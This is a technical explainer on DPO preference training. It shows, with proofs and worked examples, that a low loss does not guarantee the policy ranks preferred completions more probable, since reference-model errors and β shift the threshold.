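# Does a low preference-training loss mean the model ranks completions correctly? The role of the reference model

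## Preference losses, the reference model and three meanings of correct ranking

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training language models on human judgements of their answers. Each preference pair in the training data, written $(x, y_w, y_l)$, consists of a prompt $x$, a completion $y_w$ that raters preferred, and a completion $y_l$ that they liked less. The loss measures how far the model has moved towards $y_w$ and away from $y_l$, relative to a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model from before DPO training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning, and wrote that its update "increases the relative log probability of preferred to dispreferred responses".

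A falling loss does not necessarily mean that the model now gives the preferred completion the higher probability. The preferred completion's log-probability relative to the rejected one's can increase a good deal and still be negative. Whether it ends up positive depends partly on its starting value, which comes from the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the opposite reading is conventional wisdom, and tests it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) still uses similar phrasing, presenting the loss as a way to "directly train the policy to satisfy human preferences".

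### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

To make a preference pair, raters read two completions of the same prompt and mark the better one. When several raters judge a pair, the preference rate α is the share who chose $y_w$. As Chen and colleagues note, most public datasets use a single rater or release only the majority's verdict, so a unanimous pair and a narrowly decided one usually look the same in training.

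Preference training normally follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train a pre-trained model to reproduce good examples of the task. The policy $\pi_\theta$, which is the model being trained on preferences, starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model. A second copy is frozen and used as the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Rafailov and colleagues had no fine-tuned model for one of their datasets, 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic, so they made one by fine-tuning a small open model, Pythia-2.8B, on the preferred completions alone. Chen and colleagues point out that a model trained this way learns to imitate $y_w$ but gets no information about how $y_w$ compares with $y_l$. There is therefore no particular reason to expect it to rank the two correctly.

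"Rank" here refers to probability. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole completion is the product of these, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi(t_i\mid x,t_{<i}),\qquad \log\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\pi(t_i\mid x,t_{<i}).$$

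To connect judgements with numbers, DPO borrows the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each completion has a reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a rater preferring one completion to another depends only on the difference in reward:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing.

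Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, uses this model in two stages. Developers fit a separate reward model to the preference pairs, then train the policy to earn high reward while staying near the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over completions has moved from the reference model's, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy may end up producing only a few high-reward answers.

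DPO keeps this objective and gets rid of the separate reward model by algebra. Suppose for the moment that the policy could be any distribution at all. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. For each prompt, the RLHF objective then equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$. The last term does not involve the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

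$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible completion. It depends only on the prompt, however, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the preference probability in terms of two language models. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, take the negative log-likelihood of the raters' choices, and the result for one pair is the DPO loss:

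$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Here $\hat r$ is the implicit reward: β times the log of the policy's probability for a completion divided by the reference model's. For the question of ranking it helps to write out both rewards and regroup the log-probabilities by model:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(m+c)\big),$$
$$m=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x),\qquad c=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x).$$

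The policy log-ratio $m$ is positive when the policy ranks the pair correctly, and the reference log-ratio $c$ is positive when the reference model ranks it wrongly. The reward margin is $\beta(m+c)$, and training changes $m$ but not $c$. Chen and colleagues split the loss into these terms. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) make the same split in *Reinforcement Learning in Vision*, but subtract a reference term of the opposite sign.

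### The common starting point

At the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, so $m=-c$ and the reward margin is zero. Since $\sigma(0)=1/2$, the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693, on every pair and for every value of β. The initial loss is therefore the same whether the reference model strongly favors the wrong completion or the right one.

This is the usual case. According to *DPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation page for DPO in the open-source training library TRL, the library uses the initial policy as the reference unless the user supplies another model, in which case the starting loss can differ. A sample log from Thinking Machines, an AI company with its own training library, shows a loss of 0.684 about 8 per cent of the way through a run, still very close to the starting loss.

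The gradient has the same limitation. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair pushes the policy towards $y_w$ and away from $y_l$ with a weight proportional to $\sigma(-\beta(m+c))$. This weight is one half for every pair at the start of training and shrinks as the reward margin grows. They accurately describe it as a measure of how wrongly the implicit reward orders the pair. But because that reward is relative to the reference model, the push weakens as the policy improves on the reference model's margin, whether or not the policy itself gives $y_w$ a higher probability than $y_l$.

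### Ranking accuracy, length-normalised ranking accuracy and reward accuracy

"The model ranks the pair correctly" can therefore mean several things, and each has its own accuracy, the share of pairs that pass:

- Ranking accuracy counts a pair when the policy gives $y_w$ at least the probability of $y_l$, that is, when $m\ge 0$.
- Length-normalised ranking accuracy makes the same comparison after dividing each completion's log-probability by its number of tokens.
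- Reward accuracy counts a pair when $y_w$ has the higher implicit reward, that is, when $m+c>0$.

In an invented pair, $y_w$ has 40 tokens and $y_l$ has 30. β is 0.1, the default used by Rafailov and colleagues. The reference model gives the wrong completion a higher probability, with $c=10$, and training moves $m$ from −10 to −4.

| | $y_w$ (40 tokens) | $y_l$ (30 tokens) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
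| Log-probability, reference model | −60 | −50 | −10 |
| Log-probability, policy after training | −58 | −54 | −4 |
| Average per token, reference model | −1.50 | −1.67 | +0.17 |
| Average per token, policy after training | −1.45 | −1.80 | +0.35 |
| Implicit reward after training | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

The loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.437, and the implicit rewards are in the right order. DPO has raised the relative log-probability of the preferred completion, making $y_w$ about 400 times more probable relative to $y_l$ than it was. But the policy is still about 55 times more likely to write $y_l$ than $y_w$, because it started out 22,000 times more likely to. The pair therefore counts as correct for reward accuracy but not for ranking accuracy.

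The size of the loss doesn't show whether the policy ranks a pair correctly unless one also knows β and $c$. With β at 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the same two sets of probabilities give a reward margin of 3 and a loss of 0.049. If the reference model ranked a different pair correctly with $c=-10$, and $m$ rises from 10 to 16, the loss is identical to that of the misranked pair at either value of β. The implicit rewards can also be in the wrong order when the policy ranks the pair correctly. If $m$ on this second pair drops from 10 to 4, the loss at β = 0.1 rises to 1.037 and the implicit rewards are misordered, but the policy still gives $y_w$ the higher probability.

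None of these figures depends on the absolute level of the probabilities. If both completions had become less likely, ending at log-probabilities of −63 and −59, the loss would still be 0.437. Hugging Face remarks that in practice DPO typically widens the gap more by making dispreferred completions less likely than by making preferred ones more likely.

### What length does to the comparison

In the table, the length-normalised order was right before any preference training. Length matters because every token multiplies the probability of a completion by a number below one. If each token has a probability of one half, a 20-token completion has a probability of about one in a million and a 40-token completion about one in a trillion, although the two are equally surprising per token. Preferred completions tend to be longer, according to earlier work that Chen and colleagues cite, so this effect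 lowers ranking accuracy.

Dividing by length removes that handicap, but the resulting average log-probability measures how predictable the text is per token under the model, so a long answer padded with stock phrases can score well. Chen and colleagues report both versions but are wary of the normalised one, because ordinary generation uses the unnormalised probabilities and it is unclear how anyone would sample from a length-normalised likelihood.

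Completion length affects reward accuracy less than it affects rankings by plain log-probability. Nearly every token lowers a completion's log-probability. The implicit reward instead sums the per-token differences between two models' log-probabilities for the same completion, and each difference can be positive or negative. Long completions can still build up larger differences in either direction. TRL's `sigmoid_norm` loss option divides this sum by the number of tokens during training.

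### Which accuracy the tools report

Developers normally see reward accuracy during a DPO run. TRL logs it as `rewards/accuracies`, which Hugging Face defines as the proportion of examples where the chosen completion has the higher implicit reward. TRL also logs the average log-probabilities of chosen and rejected completions separately. These averages cannot show how many pairs are in the right order, and no documented metric counts the pairs with $m\ge 0$.

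The Thinking Machines guide with the sample log likewise defines "accuracy" as that of the implicit reward model. A shorter Thinking Machines page, *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, describes it as "how often the model prefers the chosen response". A reader who saw only that description could reasonably take it to mean ranking accuracy.

Benchmarks for reward models mostly follow the same practice. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) scores a DPO model by comparing $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the two completions and records a win when the verified better one has the higher value. Its overall score of 76.1 for Tülu 2 DPO 70B, an open model, is a weighted average of these win rates and does not directly show which completions the model itself gives higher probability. *RMGAP* (2026) uses the same difference of log-probabilities, summed over tokens. It leaves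 out β, which doesn't affect the results because multiplying both rewards by the same positive number cannot change their order.

*RM-Bench* (2024) makes an exception when a DPO model's reference model is unavailable, setting $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ to 1 for every completion. The reference terms then vanish, and the score becomes a ranking accuracy, ties aside. Two DPO models in the same results table may therefore have been measured on different quantities.

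### The case for each measure

Chen and colleagues prefer ranking accuracy because users receive text sampled from $\pi_\theta$, not from the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If the policy gives a harmful answer 55 times the probability of a safe one, the harmful answer is still much more likely, even if the factor was 22,000 before training. They use ranking accuracy to study preference training and do not recommend it as a measure of a model's quality.

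The argument for reward accuracy is that it tests what the loss fits. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, for any reference model that gives every completion a non-zero probability, any reward function can be written as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt and so doesn't affect comparisons between completions of the same prompt. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) builds on the fact that a finished DPO run therefore yields a reward model along with the policy. Scoring other completions with this reward model requires the ratio, not the policy's probabilities alone.

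The ideal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference model's probability for each completion by a factor that grows with the reward, so it keeps part of the reference model's order by design. The RLHF objective does not require the better completion always to be the more probable one. A model can therefore give some pairs the wrong probability order and still be trained successfully, at least by the standard the loss sets.

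## Proofs about one pair: how low the loss must be

A DPO training log records the loss, but the sign of $m$ determines whether the model ranks a pair correctly. For a single pair, the two are easy to relate because the loss $-\log\sigma(\beta(m+c))$ always falls as $m+c$ rises. Chen and colleagues use this fact to prove Proposition 2.6, which covers pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly, and Theorem 4.1, which covers every pair.

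### When the reference model is right

**Proposition 2.6.** Suppose the reference model gives $y_w$ at least the probability of $y_l$, so that $c\le 0$. If the DPO loss on the pair is at most 0.6, the policy also gives $y_w$ at least the probability of $y_l$.

*Proof.* A loss of at most 0.6 means that

$$\sigma(\beta(m+c))\;\ge\;e^{-0.6}\approx 0.549\;>\;0.5=\sigma(0).$$

Since σ is an increasing function and β is positive, $m+c>0$, which is to say $m>-c$. By assumption $-c\ge 0$, so $m>0$. ∎

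The proof needs no assumption about the reference model up to the line $m>-c$. The steps to that point show that the rewards are in the correct order for any pair with a loss below log 2. Only the last step uses the assumption about the reference model, to infer from a gain over the reference that the probabilities are also in the correct order.

The proof works for any $L$ in place of 0.6 if $e^{-L}$ is at least one half, so $L$ can be as large as log 2, about 0.693. Log 2 itself works because ranking accuracy counts a tie as correct. No larger number works for all such pairs, because if the reference model gives the two completions equal probability, any loss above log 2 means that $m$ is negative. Using 0.6 is slightly stricter than necessary and forces the reward margin to be at least 0.196. At β = 0.1, this puts $m$ at least 1.96 above its starting value.

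Log 2 is also the loss on every pair before training begins, so an untrained copy of the reference model satisfies the log 2 version of the condition. The proposition therefore shows only that if the reference model ranks a pair correctly, and the policy favours the preferred completion at least as strongly as the reference model does, the policy also ranks the pair correctly. Chen and colleagues call the result a sanity check and concede that its condition on the reference model makes it "somewhat moot". Later in the paper, however, they cite it to support the statement that DPO directly optimises ranking accuracy. The proof doesn't establish this, because it doesn't cover pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly.

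### The exact threshold for any pair

**Theorem 4.1.** For a pair with reference log-ratio $c$, the policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if

$$\mathcal{L}\;\le\;-\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

*Proof.* With $c$ and β fixed, the loss is a function of $m$ alone:

$$\mathcal{L}(m)=-\log\sigma(\beta(m+c))=\log\!\big(1+e^{-\beta(m+c)}\big).$$

The exponential shrinks as $m$ grows, so the function is strictly decreasing. At $m=0$ it equals $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. Hence the loss is at or below that value exactly when $m\ge 0$. ∎

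The threshold is the loss of a policy that gives the two completions equal probability. If $c\le 0$ it is at least log 2, so Proposition 2.6 follows as a special case. If $c$ is positive the threshold is below log 2, and once βc is large it is close to $e^{-\beta c}$, which means that it shrinks exponentially as the reference model's error grows. At β = 0.1 the values are:

| $c$ | Probability of $y_l$ relative to $y_w$ under the reference model | Highest loss at which the policy ranks the pair correctly |
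|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1/22,000 | 1.313 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.644 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 0.313 |
| 30 | about 10¹³ | 0.049 |
| 50 | about 5 × 10²¹ | 0.0067 |

Ordinary text easily produces ratios as large as those in the middle column. If two 100-token completions differ by 0.1 in average log-probability per token, $c$ is already 10. In this sense, Chen and colleagues can describe such errors as mild.

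Much larger values occur in real data. Chen and colleagues list training pairs from Anthropic's dialogues that have reference log-ratios above 400 when Pythia-2.8B is the reference model. The largest is 457.6, for a pair in which the user has just said that they will check a VPN service on a review site. The preferred reply is a paragraph of about 150 words on how to compare VPNs, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." Most of the gap must come from length. The threshold for this pair is about 10⁻²⁰ at β = 0.1, and only 0.010 at β = 0.01, the lowest value in the hyperparameter search for this model. The loss at the best checkpoint, averaged over three runs, was 3.05. That is more than four times the starting loss, so in at least one run the policy favored the rejected reply even more strongly than the reference model did.

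The same paper gives three pairs with a small positive $c$, which a policy should be able to correct easily. In two of them, $c$ is 0.28 and 0.45, and the average losses over three runs are 0.19 and 0.16. Losses are never negative, so no run can have had a loss above three times the average, which is 0.57 for the first pair and 0.48 for the second. If β was 0.1, the thresholds are 0.679 and 0.671, so all three runs ranked both pairs correctly. In the third pair, $c$ is 0.26 and the average loss is 0.86. The threshold for a pair that the reference model ranks wrongly is at most 0.693 for any β, so at least one run misranked this pair, although the reference model was almost undecided.

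The theorem converts a condition on probabilities into a condition on the loss. It doesn't show whether training can reach a given loss, so it doesn't by itself prove Chen and colleagues' conclusion that moderate errors in the reference model can make a wrong order "virtually impossible" for DPO to correct. For a pair with $c=50$ and two 100-token completions, training would need to raise the log-probability of each token in the preferred completion by an average of only 0.25, and lower it by the same amount in the other. Whether training makes changes of that size is an empirical question.

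### What β changes

The policy starts at $m=-c$. To rank the pair correctly, it has to raise $m$ by $c$, which means multiplying the probability of $y_w$ relative to $y_l$ by $e^c$. This requirement doesn't depend on β, which affects only the loss that corresponds to a given increase in $m$.

For a pair with $c=10$, the threshold is 0.644 at β = 0.01, 0.313 at β = 0.1, 0.0067 at β = 0.5 and 0.000045 at β = 1. The probabilities are the same in all four cases. With β = 0.01, the loss on this pair has fallen only from 0.693 to 0.644 by the time the policy ranks the pair correctly. With β = 1, the loss can fall to 0.001 while the pair is still misranked, with $m$ at about −3.1. Losses from runs with different values of β are therefore a poor way to compare how well the policies rank completions.

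Solving the loss for $m$ gives

$$m=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1}{e^{\mathcal{L}}-1}-c.$$

A developer who knows β and $c$ can thus calculate the policy log-ratio exactly from the loss on a pair. Computing $c$ takes one pass of the reference model over the data. Chen and colleagues recommend computing it before training to identify the pairs that will be hard to learn.

The formula also shows that no fixed loss is low enough for every pair, because a large enough error in the reference model leaves the order wrong. At β = 0.1, a loss of 0.01 ensures the correct order for values of $c$ up to 46, and a loss of 0.001 ensures it up to about 69.

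### Reward order and probability order along the loss scale

Each pair has two critical losses. At log 2 the reward order changes, and at $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$ the probability order changes. Which of the two is lower depends on the reference model. With β = 0.1 and a reference log-ratio of 10 in either direction, the zones are as follows, counting tied rewards as a wrong reward order:

| Reference model | Loss on the pair | Reward order | Probability order |
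|---|---|---|---|
| Right ($c=-10$) | below 0.693 | right | right |
| Right ($c=-10$) | 0.693 to 1.313 | wrong | right |
| Right ($c=-10$) | above 1.313 | wrong | wrong |
| Wrong ($c=10$) | 0.313 or below | right | right |
| Wrong ($c=10$) | above 0.313 and below 0.693 | right | wrong |
| Wrong ($c=10$) | 0.693 or above | wrong | wrong |

If the reference model ranks the pair correctly, the policy can lose up to 10 units of log-ratio before the rejected completion becomes the more probable one. If the reference model ranks it incorrectly, the loss starts at 0.693, and training must lower it past the range where the rewards are in the right order but the probabilities are not. For the invented pair whose loss fell to 0.437, training stopped partway through that range.

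Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this "premature satisfaction". They are concerned with the size of the gradient. In their example, β = 1, $c=3$ and $m=-1$ (they write the reference term with the opposite sign, as −3). The policy still gives $y_l$ 2.7 times the probability of $y_w$, but the weight on the pair's gradient has already fallen from 0.5 at the start to 0.119. The loss is 0.127, which is above the threshold of 0.049.

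The weight is $\sigma(-\beta(m+c))$, which equals $1-e^{-\mathcal{L}}$ because $\sigma(\beta(m+c))=e^{-\mathcal{L}}$. When the loss is small, the weight is nearly equal to the loss. For a pair with $c=50$ at β = 0.1, the weight is therefore 0.0067 when the policy is just about to correct the pair, about one seventy-fifth of what it was at the start.

To see what that does to training time, suppose the pair were the only one in the dataset and gradient descent could adjust $m$ directly, in very small steps. The time needed to bring $m$ from $-c$ to zero would be proportional to

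$$\frac{\beta c+e^{\beta c}-1}{\beta^2}.$$

At β = 0.1, a pair with $c=50$ would take about 56 times as long to correct as a pair with $c=10$, although $m$ has only five times as far to go. Real training adjusts parameters that all the pairs share, so other pairs can speed up a correction or slow it down. "Satisfaction" is a slightly misleading word for this slowdown because the weight never reaches zero or changes sign, though the slowdown is severe at large βc.

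Reference models often rank pairs wrongly. Yuan and colleagues measured the reference log-ratio on UltraFeedback, a collection of about 61,000 training pairs judged by GPT-4, using three versions of Llama-3-8B as the reference. The stronger versions ranked fewer pairs wrongly, but even one already trained with SimPO ranked about 45 per cent of them wrongly. SimPO is a form of preference training that uses the policy's own length-normalised probabilities and no reference model.

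### From one pair to a dataset

Training logs normally give an average over many pairs. Chen and colleagues remark that Markov's inequality extends their single-pair results to a low average loss, and leave the details to the reader. Let $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$ be the average loss over $n$ equally weighted pairs. Every pair with a wrong reward order has a loss of at least log 2, and no pair has a negative loss. If $k$ pairs have the wrong reward order, the total loss is therefore at least $k\log 2$, and dividing by $n$ gives

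$$\frac{k}{n}\;\le\;\frac{\bar{\mathcal{L}}}{\log 2}.$$

If the average loss is 0.3, at most 43 per cent of pairs can have their rewards in the wrong order. If it is 0.1, at most 14 per cent can. The starting loss gives no information about the order, because the limit there is 100 per cent.

The true share of wrong pairs is usually smaller than the limit. The two are equal only if every wrong pair has a loss of exactly log 2 and every other pair has a loss of zero. In practice, some wrong pairs have losses well above log 2. The VPN pair, with a loss of 3.05, adds as much to the average as 4.4 pairs at log 2.

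If the total loss over $n$ pairs is below log 2, then each pair's loss is below log 2 and every reward order is right. This is the same as an average loss below $\log 2/n$. For 61,000 pairs, that is about 0.000011, which is so low that the guarantee is only of theoretical interest.

The same argument carries over to probability order, but only for pairs that the reference model ranks correctly. A policy that misranks such a pair has a loss above log 2, so at most a share $\bar{\mathcal{L}}/\log 2$ of the dataset can consist of pairs that the reference model had right and the policy has wrong. For the remaining pairs the argument gives nothing, and they have to be added in full:

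$$\text{share misranked}\;\le\;\text{share with }c>0\;+\;\frac{\bar{\mathcal{L}}}{\log 2}.$$

If the reference model ranks 45 per cent of pairs incorrectly, this inequality cannot guarantee a ranking accuracy above 55 per cent, however low the average loss.

Knowing the size of the reference model's errors helps somewhat. If no pair has a reference log-ratio above $C$, every misranked pair has a loss above $-\log\sigma(\beta C)$, so the share of misranked pairs is less than the average loss $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$ divided by that threshold. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $C = 10$, the threshold is 0.313, so an average loss of 0.049 keeps the misranked share below 16 per cent. At $C = 50$, the threshold falls to 0.0067, and the bound gives no information unless the average loss is below that.

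The gap between the two kinds of order can be as wide as the accuracies allow. Take β = 0.1, and let every pair in the dataset have $c=50$ and $m=-20$. Then:

- The reward margin on every pair is $0.1\times(-20+50)=3$, so the average loss is 0.049.
- Every preferred completion has the higher implicit reward, so reward accuracy is 100 per cent.
- Every rejected completion has the higher probability, by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, so ranking accuracy is 0 per cent.

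On this dataset, training has made each preferred completion about $10^{13}$ times more probable relative to its rival. The ranking is still wrong where the reference model favoured the rival by an even larger factor. If every pair had $c=-10$ and $m=40$ instead, the average loss and the reward accuracy would be the same, but ranking accuracy would be 100 per cent.

These datasets are deliberately uniform, whereas real reference log-ratios vary a great deal from pair to pair. The examples prove that a low average loss does not imply high ranking accuracy, but they don't show how often training produces a low loss without high accuracy.

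### Identity preference optimisation

The proof of Theorem 4.1 relies only on the fact that the DPO loss always falls as $m$ rises. Any other strictly decreasing function of $m+c$ would also have an exact threshold, equal to its value at $m=0$. The loss used in identity preference optimisation (IPO), a well-known alternative to DPO, does not always fall as $m$ rises.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proposed IPO because of a weakness in DPO's tie to the reference model. If raters always prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite reward difference, and the ideal DPO policy gives $y_l$ zero probability for any β. The same can happen when raters disagree but the dataset records only one rater's choice.

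Azar and colleagues therefore built an objective on the preference probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. Their loss compares $m+c$ with $1/\tau$ if the first completion wins and with zero if it loses, where τ has the role that β has in DPO. Counting each recorded pair once in each order gives

$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(m+c-\tfrac1\tau\big)^2+(m+c)^2\Big]=\Big(m+c-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2+\frac{1}{4\tau^2}.$$

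The last term is a constant, so training can ignore it. What is left is the usual IPO loss, and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives it as an average of such squares over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(m+c-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2.$$

DPO can always lower its loss on a pair by raising $m$ further, but IPO's loss reaches its minimum at $m+c=1/(2\tau)$ and rises beyond it. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this target is the same for every pair. This is a problem for ranking because the reference model's errors differ from pair to pair.

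At zero loss, $m=1/(2\tau)-c$. If $c$ is greater than $1/(2\tau)$, $m$ is negative, so the policy ranks the pair wrongly even at the lowest possible loss. For example, if $\tau=0.1$ and $c=10$, then $m=5-10=-5$ at zero loss, and the policy gives the rejected completion 148 times the probability of the preferred one.

Before training, $m+c=0$ on this pair and the loss is 25. If training raised $m$ to zero, making the two completions equally probable, $m+c$ would be 10 and the loss would again be 25. Raising $m$ above zero, so that $y_w$ became the more probable completion, would push the loss above 25. Any loss below 25 on this pair therefore guarantees that the policy ranks it wrongly.

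For smaller errors a low loss does guarantee the right order. Chen and colleagues prove this in an appendix where $c$ has the opposite sign from the one in their main text. In the sign convention of Theorem 4.1, the result is that if $c\le 1/(2\tau)$, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}\le\Big(\frac{1}{2\tau}-c\Big)^2\quad\text{implies}\quad m\ge 0.$$

We can prove this by taking square roots. The distance between $m+c$ and $1/(2\tau)$ is at most $1/(2\tau)-c$, so $m+c$ is at least $c$, which means $m$ is at least zero.

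The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the loss is the same at equal distances above and below the target. Let τ = 0.1 and $c=2$, so the threshold is 9. Policies with $m=10$ and $m=-4$ are 7 above and 7 below the target, so both have a loss of 49, but only the first ranks the pair correctly. Above the threshold, then, the IPO loss does not determine the order even when τ and $c$ are known, whereas the DPO loss always does when β and $c$ are known.

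Chen and colleagues suggest two ways to make zero IPO loss imply a correct ranking. One is to choose τ small enough that $1/(2\tau)$ exceeds the reference model's largest error. For the VPN pair, with $c=457.6$, τ would have to be about 0.0011. This would set a target of about 458 for every pair, including those the reference model already ranks correctly, and would largely give up the closeness to the reference model that IPO was meant to preserve. The other is to give each pair a margin that depends on its $c$. If that margin is $c$ plus a constant, $c$ cancels out of the loss, and training no longer depends on the reference model.

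## Proofs about the ideal optimum: when perfect training still misranks

Even perfect training does not always bring a pair's loss down to its threshold, the loss at which the pair's order becomes correct. When raters disagree about a pair, the policy with the lowest average loss over all their votes has a finite reward margin. If that margin is too small to offset the reference model's error, this optimal policy still gives the rejected completion $y_l$ a higher probability than the preferred completion $y_w$.

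### The optimum for a known preference rate

Chen and colleagues work out where the optimum lies, assuming that the data contain the true preference rate α, preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the policy can represent the solution, and training finds it exactly.

**Theorem 3.1.** Under these assumptions, DPO and RLHF both give the pair the policy log-ratio

$$m^*=-c+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

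*Proof for DPO.* Let $p=\sigma(\beta(m+c))$, the preference probability that the policy implies. A share α of the votes has a loss of $-\log p$ and the rest have a loss of $-\log(1-p)$, so the average is

$$-\alpha\log p-(1-\alpha)\log(1-p).$$

Its derivative, $-\alpha/p+(1-\alpha)/(1-p)$, is zero only at $p=\alpha$, where the average is lowest. Hence $\beta(m^*+c)=\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, and solving for $m^*$ gives the result. ∎

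*Proof for RLHF.* The best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, so its log-ratio is $-c$ plus $1/\beta$ times the reward difference. Under the Bradley–Terry model the reward difference is $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$. ∎

Chen and colleagues point out that the theorem follows easily from earlier work. They credit Peters and Schaal's 2007 paper on reward-weighted regression, Korbak and colleagues' 2022 paper *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and Go and colleagues' 2023 paper on aligning models by minimising f-divergences. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) traces the same optimum to the literature on control as inference. Chen and colleagues' contribution is to express this optimum in terms of preference rates and apply it to ranking.

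The raters' contribution to the formula doesn't depend on the reference model, so with β = 0.1 and α = 0.8, perfect training raises $m$ by 13.9 on every pair. That is enough to correct a pair that starts at −10, but a pair that starts at −30 only reaches −16.1 and is still misranked.

### How large a majority the optimum needs

The optimum gives $y_w$ the higher probability only if $m^*>0$, which is to say

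$$\alpha>\sigma(\beta c).$$

If the reference model already ranks the pair correctly, $\sigma(\beta c)$ is at most one half and any majority is large enough. Perfect training on true preference rates therefore never spoils a correct order. If the reference model ranks the pair wrongly, the required majority depends on both its error and β:

| β | Majority needed when $c=10$ | Majority needed when $c=30$ |
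|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.525 | 0.574 |
| 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.953 |
| 1 | 0.99995 | $1-9\times10^{-14}$ |

At β = 0.1, a perfectly trained model ranks a pair with $c=10$ correctly only if about three-quarters of raters favour $y_w$, and a pair with $c=30$ only if about 95% do. At β = 0.01, a 58% majority is enough for either pair. At β = 1, one dissenter in 20,000 raters is enough to leave the first pair in the wrong order, and the second pair requires a majority too large for any survey to establish.

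A small β makes the test easier to pass, but it also magnifies errors in the estimated preference rate. An error of 0.5 in the estimated log-odds moves $m^*$ by 5 at β = 0.1 and by 50 at β = 0.01. According to *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), DPO needs a large β to avoid overfitting to the reward function, but a large β brings high bias. For ranking, that bias includes the reference model's mistakes.

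Applying the test to every pair gives the idealised ranking accuracy, the ranking accuracy of a policy that optimises the objective perfectly on the true preference rates. For $n$ pairs, Chen and colleagues' Corollary 3.3 amounts to

$$\mathcal{R}^*=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[\alpha_i>\sigma(\beta c_i)\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to train a model to compute it. It takes the reference model's log-probabilities, β, and several votes on each pair.

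The idealised accuracy can be too high because it treats unanimous votes as near-certainty. Chen and colleagues use a dataset with four raters per pair, so a majority is either three to one or unanimous. At β = 0.1, the ideal optimum for a three-to-one vote can correct reference errors up to 11. A unanimous vote would make the formula infinite, so they set the minority share to 0.001, which raises the limit to 69. But if the true preference rate for $y_w$ is 0.8, all four raters will choose it 41 per cent of the time, even though the true optimum corrects errors only up to 13.9.

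### The same test in terms of loss

The required majority and the single-pair threshold are the same condition. At the optimum $\sigma(\beta(m^*+c))=\alpha$, so the loss on a label that agrees with the majority is $-\log\alpha$. Theorem 4.1 requires a loss of at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$ for a correct order, and

$$-\log\alpha\le-\log\sigma(\beta c)\quad\text{exactly when}\quad\alpha\ge\sigma(\beta c).$$

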